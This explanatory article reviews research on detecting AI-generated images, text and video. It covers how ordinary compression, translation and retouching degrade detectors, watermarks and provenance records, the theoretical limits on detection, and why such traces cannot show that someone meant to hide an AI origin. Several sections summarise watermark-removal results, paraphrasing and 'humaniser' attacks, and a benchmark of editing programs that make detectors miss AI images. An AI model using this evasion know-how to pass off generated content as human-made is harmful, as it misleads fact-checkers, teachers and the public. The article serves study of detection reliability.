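# Telling ordinary processing apart from deliberate laundering in the detection of AI-generated content

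## Background on detectors, watermarks, provenance records and laundering

Detecting AI-generated content means determining whether an AI system made a text, image, video or recording. Fact-checkers do this with suspicious footage, universities with essays, and social platforms with user uploads. They have three main kinds of tool. A detector is a program that estimates from the content alone whether an AI made it. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system places in its own output and that a matching decoder can read. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes the file's origin and edits.

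Content rarely reaches these tools unchanged. Apps compress photographs, editors crop them, and authors send manuscripts to translators and copy-editors. Ordinary processing is any such change made for a reason other than hiding where the content came from. Laundering is processing intended to make the content's AI origin undetectable.

### Origin, processing and purpose

People arguing about a suspicious file often conflate three questions: whether an AI made it, whether anything has changed it since, and whether whoever changed it meant to hide something.

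The origin of a piece of content and the purpose of any later processing can vary independently. Origin is a fact about the content's history, and researchers who build test collections treat it that way. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels each image as real or AI-made by its original source alone, regardless of later processing. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2024) counts a compressed, cropped or resized photograph as real as long as a camera sensor captured the scene. Purpose is a different kind of fact because it concerns the person who processed the content.

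Detectors, watermarks and provenance records all address the origin of content. Processing disturbs them because it alters the pixels, words or attached data they depend on. None of them measures purpose, but people often treat the results as evidence of it. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video from Georgia that one side presented as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. Analysis wrongly flagged the video as AI because of some blurred sections and a red circle marking a key area. The human experts who reviewed the result called these standard editing overlays, not deception.

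Researchers have no agreed definition of text generated by a large language model (LLM), as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. One definition they collected covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Under that definition, a researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English has produced machine-generated text. Under a narrower one, she has processed a human text. Either way, the detector's only input is the English version. Geng and Poibeau conclude that people should treat detector results as references and not as decisive, and they warn in particular against basing accusations of misconduct on them.

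### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector gives content a score and reports "AI" if the score is above a set threshold. Most developers train the detector to tell human-made and AI-generated examples apart. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one without such training in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*. They started from a vision-language model, a neural network that turns pictures and sentences into points in one shared space. They then wrote pairs of descriptions that differ only in authenticity, such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist". The average difference between the two sides gives a direction in the space, and an image's score is how far it lies along that direction, minus a correction for file format, type of picture and subject. They picked the threshold that worked best on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images.

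The correction for format matters because format can be mistaken for evidence of origin. In typical training collections, the real images are mostly JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression, and the generated ones are mostly PNGs, which lose none. Trained detectors therefore learn to treat the JPEG format as a sign of authenticity. Xu and colleagues found that format affects scores even without training. When they saved the same 80 photographs in 132 other combinations of size and compression, the uncorrected scores typically moved by about 0.9 of a standard deviation, nearly as much as scores usually vary between real photographs.

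Suppose a detector reports any image scoring above 50 as AI-made. It gives five human photographs the scores 30, 35, 40, 48 and 60, and five AI images the scores 45, 55, 70, 80 and 85. The photograph at 60 is a false positive, meaning human-made content that the detector reports as AI-made. The AI image at 45 is a false negative, meaning AI-made content that the detector reports as human-made or does not report at all. Each error rate is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 65 removes the false positive but makes the detector miss the AI image at 55 as well, so the false positive rate falls to 0% and the false negative rate rises to 40%.

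AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI item above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten files make 25 pairs of one AI image and one photograph. The AI image has the higher score in 22 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.88.

If compression lowers the scores of all ten files by 25 points, their order does not change, so the AUC is still 0.88. But with the threshold back at 50, the detector misses three of the five AI images. If compression instead raised every score by 12 points, the detector would flag three of the five real photographs, again with the same AUC. A reported AUC is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a detector makes at a fixed threshold on files that have circulated online.

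Over 24 test collections, the detector of Xu and colleagues reached a mean AUC of 98.2%, but its accuracy at its fixed threshold averaged 93.7% across real and generated images. The best existing detector had a mean AUC of 94.0%, and none exceeded 88.0% average accuracy. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors do more harm.

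### How watermarks and provenance records work

A watermark starts with a secret key and usually a message, such as an identifier for the model or the user. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which the system first adds redundancy to the message, so that a decoder can still recover it after some damage. The system then uses the key to turn the result into a faint pattern, which it adds to the image during or after generation. A decoder with the key computes a score for the pattern and compares it with a threshold, so watermarks have false positives and false negatives too. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. Content may lack a watermark because a person made it, because the model that generated it adds no mark, as is common with openly released models, or because the mark did not survive. Cao and colleagues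 define robustness as survival of "intentional or unintentional alterations" and list compression, cropping and resizing alongside deliberate removal, so an engineer can test a mark against compression without considering why someone compressed the file.

The main example of a provenance record is Content Credentials, a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body with over 300 members. The record contains statements about the file, such as which tool created or edited it, along with the signer's digital signature and a code computed from the file's data. C2PA (2025) explains that any change to the file invalidates the record unless the software making the change writes a new one. This makes tampering evident, but it also makes the record easy to lose. Social media platforms alter an image's resolution or quality when they display it, and platforms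 that do not support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the record, even when no viewer could see a difference. A valid record shows who signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true.

Missing records are also normal. Young and colleagues expect that, until adoption spreads, most files checked will have no record, no readable watermark and no match in a database of known files. Treating that result as suspicious would cast doubt on most existing photographs.

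### Three files in one messaging app

People might forward a press photograph of a flood and an AI image of a similar flood through the same messaging app, which shrinks and recompresses everything it carries. Another sender might compress the AI image again before forwarding it, hoping that detectors will miss it.

| File | Origin | Processing | Purpose of the processing | Error it can produce |
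|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press photograph | Camera | App compression | Saving data | False positive |
| AI image, forwarded normally | AI | App compression | Saving data | False negative |
| AI image, compressed on purpose | AI | Sender's compression, then app compression | Hiding the origin | False negative |

The app has probably stripped any Content Credential from the photograph and any provenance record from the AI image. A watermark in the AI image may have survived both rounds of compression, only the first, or neither.

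Li and colleagues tested something close to the first two rows at scale. They sent 10,000 real images, 6,000 of them from news photography sites such as Reuters Pictures, and 10,000 AI images through two to six rounds on WhatsApp, Telegram, X and five other platforms. They ran 17 detectors on the images before and after. Accuracy on the AI images fell for 14 of the 17. The worst affected detector, SAFE, recognised 98% of the AI images before and under 1% after. Its accuracy on real images rose from 88% to 99% because it had almost stopped flagging images as AI-generated.

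Forwarding more often makes detectors miss AI-generated images than wrongly flag real ones. Accuracy on real images rose for 12 of the 17 detectors, and the largest fall was under five percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to compression artefacts, lower resolution and distorted colour. Treating JPEG as a sign of authenticity would also push scores towards "real". Most of these detectors had trained on images from one older generator, with some further training on the new collection, so the exact accuracy levels may not carry over to a detector from 2026, though the direction of the change probably does. Xu and colleagues still found that most current detectors did clearly worse on images collected from the web and social platforms.

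Detectors do sometimes mistake the press photograph for an AI image, however. AIDE, which kept most of its accuracy on forwarded AI images, wrongly labelled 21% of forwarded real images as AI-made, about the same share as before forwarding. Compression can add to the problem. JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) reports that the visible edges of those blocks resemble the traces that detectors of manipulated images look for. According to *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), each reposting may add more of these artefacts while wearing away the genuine traces. People do no better than software. Among the 192 volunteers whom Li and colleagues tested, those who judged everyday scenes recognised 65% of the original AI images but only 47% of the forwarded ones, and their accuracy on real images fell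 from 82% to 72% after forwarding.

The detectors failed in that experiment even though nobody was trying to hide anything. The deliberate sender in the table's last row gets the same false negative as the innocent one, by the same means. The extra round of compression does not show that the sender acted deliberately, because ordinary forwarding routinely adds rounds too. An innocent and a deliberate copy made with the same software and settings can be identical byte for byte.

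"Laundering" is an awkward word for a forensic finding because it names a purpose, while most of the operations involved are also used in ordinary processing. Compression and resizing save bandwidth. A non-native speaker may use an LLM to rephrase a paragraph of her own research, and someone else may use one to disguise an essay that another LLM wrote. Vendors do sell a few tools specifically for concealment, such as humanisers, which rewrite AI text so that detectors do not flag it.

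### Real images that look synthetic

Processing can also make a real image look synthetic, and researchers in image forensics first used the word "laundering" for this case. Mandelli and colleagues use it for passing a real photograph through a generative model that redraws the picture while keeping its content. The copy looks almost exactly like the original but carries the traces of a generator. A detector that had never trained on such copies scored the great majority of those made from real face photographs as synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues worry most about photographs of abuse, which investigators might dismiss as fabrications, leaving a real victim unprotected.

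Mandelli and colleagues class the copies as synthetic because a model produced their pixels, so the detector is not exactly wrong to flag them. The mistake is to conclude from this label that what a copy shows never happened.

Provenance records can be misread in the same way. Young and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone uses a generative tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph, and the tool attaches a truthful record that AI modified part of the image. If a website displays only "AI-generated or modified", opponents of the photograph can use the label to dismiss it. If the website shows the original and the edited region, viewers can judge how little has changed. Such a record can also appear without an attacker, because some photo applications apply AI touch-ups automatically, and the photographer may never know.

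## What theory says can be recovered from a processed file

Most of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed more AI images after the images were sent through messaging apps. Better detectors could avoid some of those misses, but only if evidence of AI origin survives in the forwarded files. Statistics and information theory set limits on how much evidence any possible detector can recover from a file.

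### Processing cannot add evidence

Let P give the probability of each possible file among AI-made files, and let Q do the same for human-made files. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of files. For the set of files a detector flags, this difference is the share of AI-made files it flags minus its false positive rate, so TV is the largest gap between those two rates that any detector could achieve. TV is 0 when the two kinds of file are statistically identical and 1 when some detector could separate them without error.

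Now apply the same processing, K, to both groups. The data processing inequality is

TV(K(P), K(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Processing can reduce the distance between the two groups or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. If a test separates the processed files by a certain gap, anyone who has the unprocessed files can get the same gap by processing them and then running that test.

Suppose a faint texture appears in 80% of AI images and 10% of photographs, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.7. If an app's compression erases the texture from half of the images that have it, 40% of AI images and 5% of photographs still show it, and TV falls to 0.35. Converting the images to a lossless format would leave TV at 0.7, because anyone could undo the conversion.

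The same rule applies to watermarks. According to *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026), no extractor can recover more of the hidden information than the marked output contains. Compressing the output afterwards can only reduce that amount.

The inequality requires that both groups go through the same processing. If people run AI images through a special tool and leave photographs alone, the tool's traces may make the groups easier to tell apart.

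### Why a particular detector can still improve

The limit applies to the best possible detector. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states it for image recognition: the best decision rule that works from extracted features never has a lower expected loss than the best rule that works from the raw image. Real detectors may use the evidence badly, and processing can help them by removing something that misled them. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman, 2025) studies a classifier that approaches the optimal one as its training data grow, and proves that for any finite number of training examples, some form of processing before classification improves its accuracy.

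Flawed test collections can produce the same effect. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that the AUC of a reconstruction-error detector built on the neural network AlexNet rose by 0.022 when the test images were heavily JPEG-compressed. Part of the gain came from a difference in file format between the real and the generated images. When the researchers first saved every image at the same high JPEG quality, the gain shrank to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining gain came from one older generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images react oddly to compression. AUC on those images rose from 0.879 to 0.979. A version of the detector built on a different network, VGG, got steadily worse with compression, with AUC falling from 0.835 to 0.775.

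Compression that treats real and generated images alike cannot create evidence of AI origin. If a detector does better on compressed files, either it was using the evidence in the uncompressed files poorly, or the test treated real and generated images differently.

### A ceiling on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, converted TV into a ceiling on AUC. For any detector,

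AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula follows from the definition of TV. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 100%. AUC is the average share caught across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so averaging the highest possible shares gives the upper bound on AUC.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI texts any detector can catch at 1% false positives |
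|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.5, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.875, and even the best detector misses about half of the AI texts if it may wrongly flag only 1% of human ones. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that for a university to catch 90% of AI texts at that false positive rate, the TV must be at least 0.89.

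Together with the data processing inequality, the ceiling on AUC shows how much ordinary processing can limit detection. If machine translation cut TV from 0.5 to 0.2, the best possible AUC would fall from 0.875 to 0.68, and retraining on translated text could not raise that limit.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as language models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely and TV shrinks. They could not test the assumption that TV shrinks directly, since there are far too many possible texts to estimate the distributions. Instead, they trained small networks on artificial sequences for which they could compute TV exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups and replacing every word or word fragment with its group's label. TV fell as the models grew in both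 experiments.

The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because replacing a vocabulary with five labels is itself a form of processing. The distance measured afterwards cannot exceed the true distance, and it could shrink while the true distance stayed the same. Geng and Poibeau also expect human and LLM text to grow more alike, but they doubt that the two will ever become identical.

TV also varies with the kind of content. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, trained a separate image generator on each of 19 collections. Detectors did best on collections of medium complexity, because the generators reproduced very simple images almost perfectly, and in very diverse collections the natural variety masked the generators' mistakes. A single accuracy figure for "AI images" averages over these differences.

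Watermarking raises the ceiling on detection, at least until someone alters the text. A watermarking model favours words in a pattern that people would almost never produce by chance, so the total variation distance (TV) between its output and human text can be close to 1 even if the prose reads naturally. Paraphrasing brings TV back down. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that when paraphrased text comes close to human text, a watermark decoder must either flag more human writing or miss more of the paraphrased output.

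### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this ceiling but apply it to a collection of texts instead of a single one. If n texts are drawn independently from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between a human collection and an AI collection approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. A TV of 0.1 per text caps AUC at 0.595 for one text, but with enough texts the two sources become almost perfectly separable. The number of texts required grows with 1/TV², so if processing halves the TV, the investigator needs about four times as many.

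Their experiments show the same trend. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Ready-made detectors improved from around 50% to around 90% as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

The mathematics is sound, and it is the better guide for a social media account with hundreds of posts, but it offers much less to a teacher with one essay. Sentences in an essay depend on each other, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of their result for dependent text, where stronger dependence requires more samples. The samples must also share one origin, which rules out an essay that a student drafted and an LLM polished in places. Geng and Poibeau suspect that much of the disagreement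 over whether LLM text is detectable comes from different assumptions about human editing and use.

Reaching the limit also requires the probability of each text under both distributions, which no detector has. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, call the distribution of authentic media "generally not known, arguably unknowable". Real detectors learn an approximation from samples, and they do worse on files that differ from those samples.

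A single image provides only one sample, but more pixels can play a similar role to more samples. In experiments by Aczel and colleagues, detection improved as resolution rose from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels. They trained a new generator for each resolution, so they did not test shrinking a finished image. By the data processing inequality, shrinking an image cannot improve the best possible detector's performance.

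When the total variation (TV) distance between two groups of files is exactly 0, the groups have the same distribution, so collecting more samples does not help an investigator tell them apart.

### How much of the editing history survives

Forensic analysts also want to know what has happened to a file since its creation. Chu, Chen and colleagues, in *Information Theoretical Limit of Operation Forensics*, asked how much of a file's processing history anyone could work out. They start from a list of M possible histories, such as one JPEG compression, two, three and so on. Analysts measure certain features of the file and try to pick the right history from the list. Chu and colleagues define "forensicability" as the mutual information between history and features, which is the number of bits by which the features reduce uncertainty about the history. When all histories are equally likely,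 the smallest possible error rate e satisfies

H(e) + e · log₂(M − 1) = log₂ M − forensicability,

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. With two possible histories, a forensicability of 1 bit allows perfect identification. Half a bit means that every method errs at least 11% of the time, and at 0 bits every method errs half the time, as a coin toss would.

*Information Theoretical Limit of Media Forensics* applies information theory to counting JPEG compressions. JPEG splits each block of pixels into 64 frequency components and rounds them, and repeated rounding leaves characteristic gaps and peaks in the statistics. These patterns become more alike as compressions accumulate. The published version concludes that analysts can expect to distinguish at most four compressions without error. That figure holds for measurements of one frequency component and for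 test collections of fewer than 20,000 images, in which a very rare error would probably not show up.

The number four depends on the chosen features, and other features may do better or worse. The whole file always contains at least as much information as any set of measurements from it. Böhme and Kirchner describe another method that counts the blocks that stop changing when someone saves the image again, which can reveal the number of earlier compressions even at the highest JPEG quality.

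Other assumptions in the calculation favor the investigator. Chu and colleagues assume that the list of possible histories is complete and the rounding steps are known, and they model only repeated compression. Files from social platforms rarely fit this model, because platforms often resize images as well as compress them. Even when these assumptions hold, some sequences of settings are hard to identify. For one sequence, the best estimator that Chu and colleagues tried made many errors in telling one compression from two.

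They also assume that all histories are equally likely, which they note is common in forensic research. That assumption can completely change the answer when someone is accused of laundering.

### Watermarks that resist every attack

A permanent watermark could avoid these problems, since its absence would show that no marking generator had made the content. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) examined whether such a watermark is possible. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the content. A weak one survives only a specified set of changes. Semi-fragile watermarks are deliberately weak in this sense, because they are designed to survive some permitted changes and break under others.

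Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to its prompt. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality and that, if repeated, lead efficiently from any good response to the others, a property called rapid mixing. Such an attacker can almost always obtain an unwatermarked output of equal or better quality without knowing the secret key or the watermarking method.

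The theorem guarantees that the output keeps its quality, but not that it keeps its meaning. For an essay assignment, the output may be a different essay that would get the same grade. A student who wants to cheat may not care, but someone spreading a particular fabricated photograph needs it to keep showing the same event.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text with three watermarking methods. To test mixing, they edited a text up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two starting texts it had come from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, but would have been right only about half the time if the edits had mixed well. The best automatic judge of quality scored 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in about 10% after human reviewers discarded texts whose quality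 had suffered.

These results show that mixing was slow and quality control was poor in the attacks tested, but they are weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. All the texts could still be traced to their starting points, even those that had lost their watermarks, so traceability does not protect the mark. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to meet as models improved, and the quality judges in the test date from 2024 or earlier. Removal may also be possible without meeting the theorem's conditions. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut one watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at 1% false positives, while only slightly damaging the text.

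Mixing also matters for working out why a watermark is missing. A fully mixed output would carry no information about its starting point, so nobody could tell from the text that it had ever been watermarked. The texts of Harel-Canada and colleagues were far from fully mixed. But the models identified each edited text's origin by comparing it with two candidate originals, which an investigator who has only the edited text cannot do.

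### Why a shared operation cannot reveal its purpose

By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone laundered a file after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if someone laundered the file, divided by its probability if nobody did.

Suppose that some senders compress similar AI images to save data and others do it to evade detectors, all with the same software and settings. Every possible file is then equally probable in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and examining a file doesn't change the probability that it was laundered. The TV between the groups and the forensicability of the purpose are both 0. Aczel and colleagues prove the matching result for real and generated images: if the two distributions are equal, no detector can be more accurate than always guessing the more common class.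 If 1% of files are laundered, always answering "not laundered" is 99% accurate but detects none of the laundered files.

This argument holds AI origin fixed. In a mixed collection, evidence that a file is AI-made raises the probability of laundering somewhat, because a human photograph has no AI origin to hide. But it raises that probability equally for an AI image that someone compressed only to save data.

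The likelihood ratio moves away from 1 only if launderers do something more often than other people do. How much this helps depends on how often other people do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 AI images all carried a watermark when they left the generator, and people later laundered 100 of them. A check finds the watermark missing from 90% of the laundered images and from 30% of the others, which lost it through ordinary processing. A separate check finds traces of a dedicated watermark-removal tool in 60% of the laundered images and 0.5% of the others.

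| Finding | Among 100 laundered images | Among 9,900 others | Chance that an image with this finding is laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Missing watermark | 90 | 2,970 | about 3% |
| Trace of a removal tool | 60 | about 50 | about 55% |

A missing watermark triples the odds that an image was laundered, but 97 of every 100 people whose images lack one did not try to hide anything. Finding the tool trace multiplies the odds by 120, yet the chance of laundering is still only about even. Checking for the trace also misses 40 of the 100 laundered images.

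Much forensic research starts from equal odds. On that assumption, the missing watermark would imply a 75% probability of laundering, and the tool trace 99%. The only change from the earlier calculation is the assumed rate of laundering, which an investigator usually has to guess.

The rate at which the removal tool's trace appears in innocent files matters as much. If it appeared in 2% of them instead of 0.5%, the chance of laundering would drop from 55% to 23%. The 30% rate of missing watermarks also makes the investigator's job easier than usual, because every image in the example began with a watermark. Most ordinary uploads never had one. If 95% of innocent files lacked a watermark and 90% of laundered files still did, a missing watermark would slightly lower the probability of laundering.

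Traces of processing often cannot support even this kind of calculation, because they do not identify the operation that left them. Böhme and Kirchner note that the way a file's data is organised may show that the file was processed but reveal little about how. Their example is an image that a social platform recompressed, which is often unavoidable, and one that somebody edited and then recompressed. An analyst who cannot tell these apart has no basis for estimating how often launderers and other people produce the trace.

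## Experiments on processed images, video and audio

In a controlled experiment, researchers take files of known origin, apply one operation at a set strength, and run the same detector before and after. Any change in the error rates is the effect of that operation at that strength. Because the researchers chose the operation themselves, the experiment cannot show how often people use it in practice, or why.

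### What detectors pick up

In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence that image detectors use into the content of the picture (objects or scenes that look wrong), its frequencies, and low-level traces in its pixels. The last two come from the way generators build a picture.

Most generators work on a small grid and enlarge it in stages, a process called upsampling. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 10, 16 and 14, and the generator fills the gaps by averaging. The row becomes 10, 13, 16, 15, 14, where every second value is the mean of its neighbours. Real generators use learned filters instead of averages, but these also leave regular dependencies between neighbouring pixels. These regularities appear as peaks at particular frequencies in a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves.

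Noise is another clue, because camera sensors leave faint irregularities in a photograph and generators leave their own texture. Wang and colleagues combined 5,000 images from each of several models, which cancelled out the content and left a distinctive pattern for each model.

Ordinary processing changes all of these signals. JPEG and video compression round fine detail most coarsely, so they weaken the peaks and the noise while adding block edges. Rounding might turn the 13 in the example into 12 and the 15 into 16, which breaks the averaging pattern. Shrinking the row back to 10, 16, 14 removes the pattern. Enlarging a real photograph in an ordinary editor can create the same pattern without any AI. Denoising smooths away both the sensor's noise and the generator's texture. Sharpening exaggerates fine detail, so it can strengthen an existing trace or hide it under the bright and dark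 outlines it adds along edges.

Some of these traces were already getting fainter before any processing. Wang and colleagues compared average frequency spectra and found clear peaks in images from some models that start from text or random noise. Models that start from an existing picture, as AI photo editors do, produced spectra much closer to those of real photographs. Detectors that rely on frequencies did moderately well on the generators they were trained on and worse on others.

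### Face-swap tests in Lausanne

Between 2021 and 2024, a group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, developed a framework for testing how ordinary processing affects detectors. Lu, Upenik and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors*, began with one detector, Capsule-Forensics, and frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of real YouTube videos and manipulated copies of them. They applied video and image compression, blurring, noise, brightness changes, enlargement and a few combinations, each to a separate copy of the test frames.

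Almost every kind of processing lowered the detector's accuracy, which was 80.3% on untouched frames, 78.9% after light JPEG compression, 68.2% after heavy video compression and 27.7% after strong added noise. Four fifths of the test videos were fakes, so a detector that always answered "fake" would also have scored about 80%. The AUC on untouched frames was only 0.71. Accuracy and F1-score (a measure that combines missed fakes with false alarms) together imply that strong noise reduced the share of fakes caught from about 86% to about 13%, and the false positive rate from about 41% to about 14%, because the detector called nearly everything real.

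Enlarging the frames by 30% with simple interpolation was the exception, raising accuracy to 83.2% and AUC to 0.75. Lu and colleagues had not expected this and left the cause open, though the detector's developers had seen the same effect. Since processing cannot add evidence, the detector must have been missing some of the evidence in the original frames. Super-resolution, in which a neural network generates plausible detail while enlarging, cut accuracy to 78.7% at the same scale.

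The later work added more detectors. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Impact of Video Processing Operations in Deepfake Detection*, tested three of them on processed video, and the full framework followed in *Assessment framework for deepfake detection in real-world situations* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2024). It covers four detectors, three of which they also tested on still images. These are some of the AUCs for detectors that had trained only on uncompressed FaceForensics++ material:

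| Operation on the test images | Capsule-Forensics | XceptionNet | UIA-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Faint noise | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Light blur | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Shrinking fourfold and enlarging again | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The same JPEG setting barely affected one detector and reduced another nearly to guessing. Training data mattered as much as the detector's design. When Capsule-Forensics was trained and tested on a different collection, Celeb-DFv2, it scored 0.99 both before and after compression at quality 60. Whether JPEG compression defeats a deepfake detector therefore depends on the detector, its training data and the compression setting.

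As a remedy, Lu and Ebrahimi applied random amounts of blur, noise, brightness change and JPEG compression to the training images. XceptionNet's average AUC over all the image tests rose from 0.60 to 0.93, while its AUC on untouched images fell only from 0.996 to 0.984. It also improved on operations not used in training, such as compression by neural networks. It still performed poorly on heavily shrunk images, with an AUC of 0.67 after sixteenfold reduction, and the same training barely helped SBIs, a detector that learns from artificially blended faces.

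Lu and Ebrahimi report only AUC for their framework, so the results don't show whether compression is more likely to make a detector flag a real interview or miss a face swap. The test material is also dated. They note that they did not test high-resolution single images from newer generators, including diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step.

### Retouching that comes with the tool

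Face-swap websites can apply processing that their users didn't ask for. For *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?* (2025), Ren, Xu and colleagues made 848 swaps on the top eight free sites in a web search, matching the two faces in each swap by race, gender and age. Two detectors with AUCs above 0.92 on academic datasets scored as low as 0.53 on these images.

Ren and colleagues used face-swapping sites to swap each face with itself. An ideal tool would return the same picture, but every site changed it, making eyelid folds more pronounced and shifting reflections in the eyes. Super-resolution models left similar changes, but smoothing and beauty filters did not. When the researchers ran two popular super-resolution models on FaceForensics++, the AUC of two detectors fell from over 0.9 to about 0.7.

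This explains only part of the failure, since an AUC of 0.7 is still well above 0.53. The websites probably also use better swapping methods than those in the older academic collection. The evidence that the sites use super-resolution is indirect, since it rests on comparing pictures. Still, the self-swap test is closer to actual use than a laboratory list of operations can be.

Retouching after the swap has a similar effect. Saeed, Haq and Malik (2025), in *Realism to Deception*, applied six face-enhancement methods to deepfakes from three collections and ran six detectors on the results. On average, detectors classified 37% to 41% of the fakes as real after plain smoothing and 73% to 75% after the strongest treatment, depending on the type of detector. As defined, these rates include any fakes that a detector would have missed without retouching, so the effect of the retouching itself is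 smaller. The rates also don't cover retouched portraits of real people, which matter more for false accusations.

### Web advice against current detectors

For newer generators, the broadest test of processing on the list is *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026). It draws on 220 public web sources, including photography blogs, forums, software repositories and AI image-tool sites. A language model turned their advice into 156 small image-processing programs. Some of the sources discuss how to escape detection, while others describe ordinary editing or how to imitate the look of film.

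The test used 105 images from five generators, including Midjourney, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. For every program and image, a language model proposed five settings without seeing any detector's answer, and the developers discarded results that no longer resembled the original closely enough. A program succeeded on an image if the detector classified at least one of the remaining versions as real. Success rates include only images that the detector had recognised as AI-made before processing.

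| Detector | Missed before any processing | Average program's success | Strongest program's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 4% | 3% | 46% |
| SIDA-13B | 6% | 5% | 25% |
| FakeShield | 39% | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31% | 22% | 67% |
| Community Forensics | 54% | 22% | 96% |
| AIDE | 19% | 23% | 100% |

The average is the better guide to what an arbitrary edit does, though it is somewhat high because each program had up to five attempts per image. On average, an edit hid about one image in thirty from one of the two best detectors and one in twenty from the other. The maximum matters for someone who already knows which program works against which detector. The two can differ widely. AIDE kept most of its accuracy when images went through messaging apps, but one program made it miss every AI image it had recognised.

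*WildFakeToolBench* also tests a worst case for detectors, in which a person can choose among eight of the programs. For every detector, more than 80% of the images had at least one version that passed as real. This is an upper limit, because *WildFakeToolBench* chose the eight programs for their success in the earlier test and counted an image as passing if any of its versions did, with up to 1,275 versions per image. The collection contains no real photographs, so the benchmark doesn't measure false positives, and a detector that labeled every image AI-made would have scored as perfectly robust.

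The language model wrote each program from a description, so the programs only approximate the apps that people actually use.

### How the choice of controls changes the verdict

A detector of AI processing needs comparison images that were processed without AI, and the choice of these images can determine the result. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, studied six commercial systems that take a picture and return a new version of it. Hill's measure divides a suspect picture and its original into grids of 37 × 37 patches, uses the neural network DINOv2 to describe each patch, and scores the suspect picture by the patches that changed most.

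In the mild test, the measure perfectly separated altered photographs from copies that had been lightly compressed as JPEGs or slightly resized, with an AUC of 1 and no false positives on 100 photographs. Hill presents this as a check on detecting AI re-rendering, but the altered photographs carried an almost invisible perturbation, computed to disturb vision models, and no image generator had redrawn them. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence about AI re-rendering than it seems.

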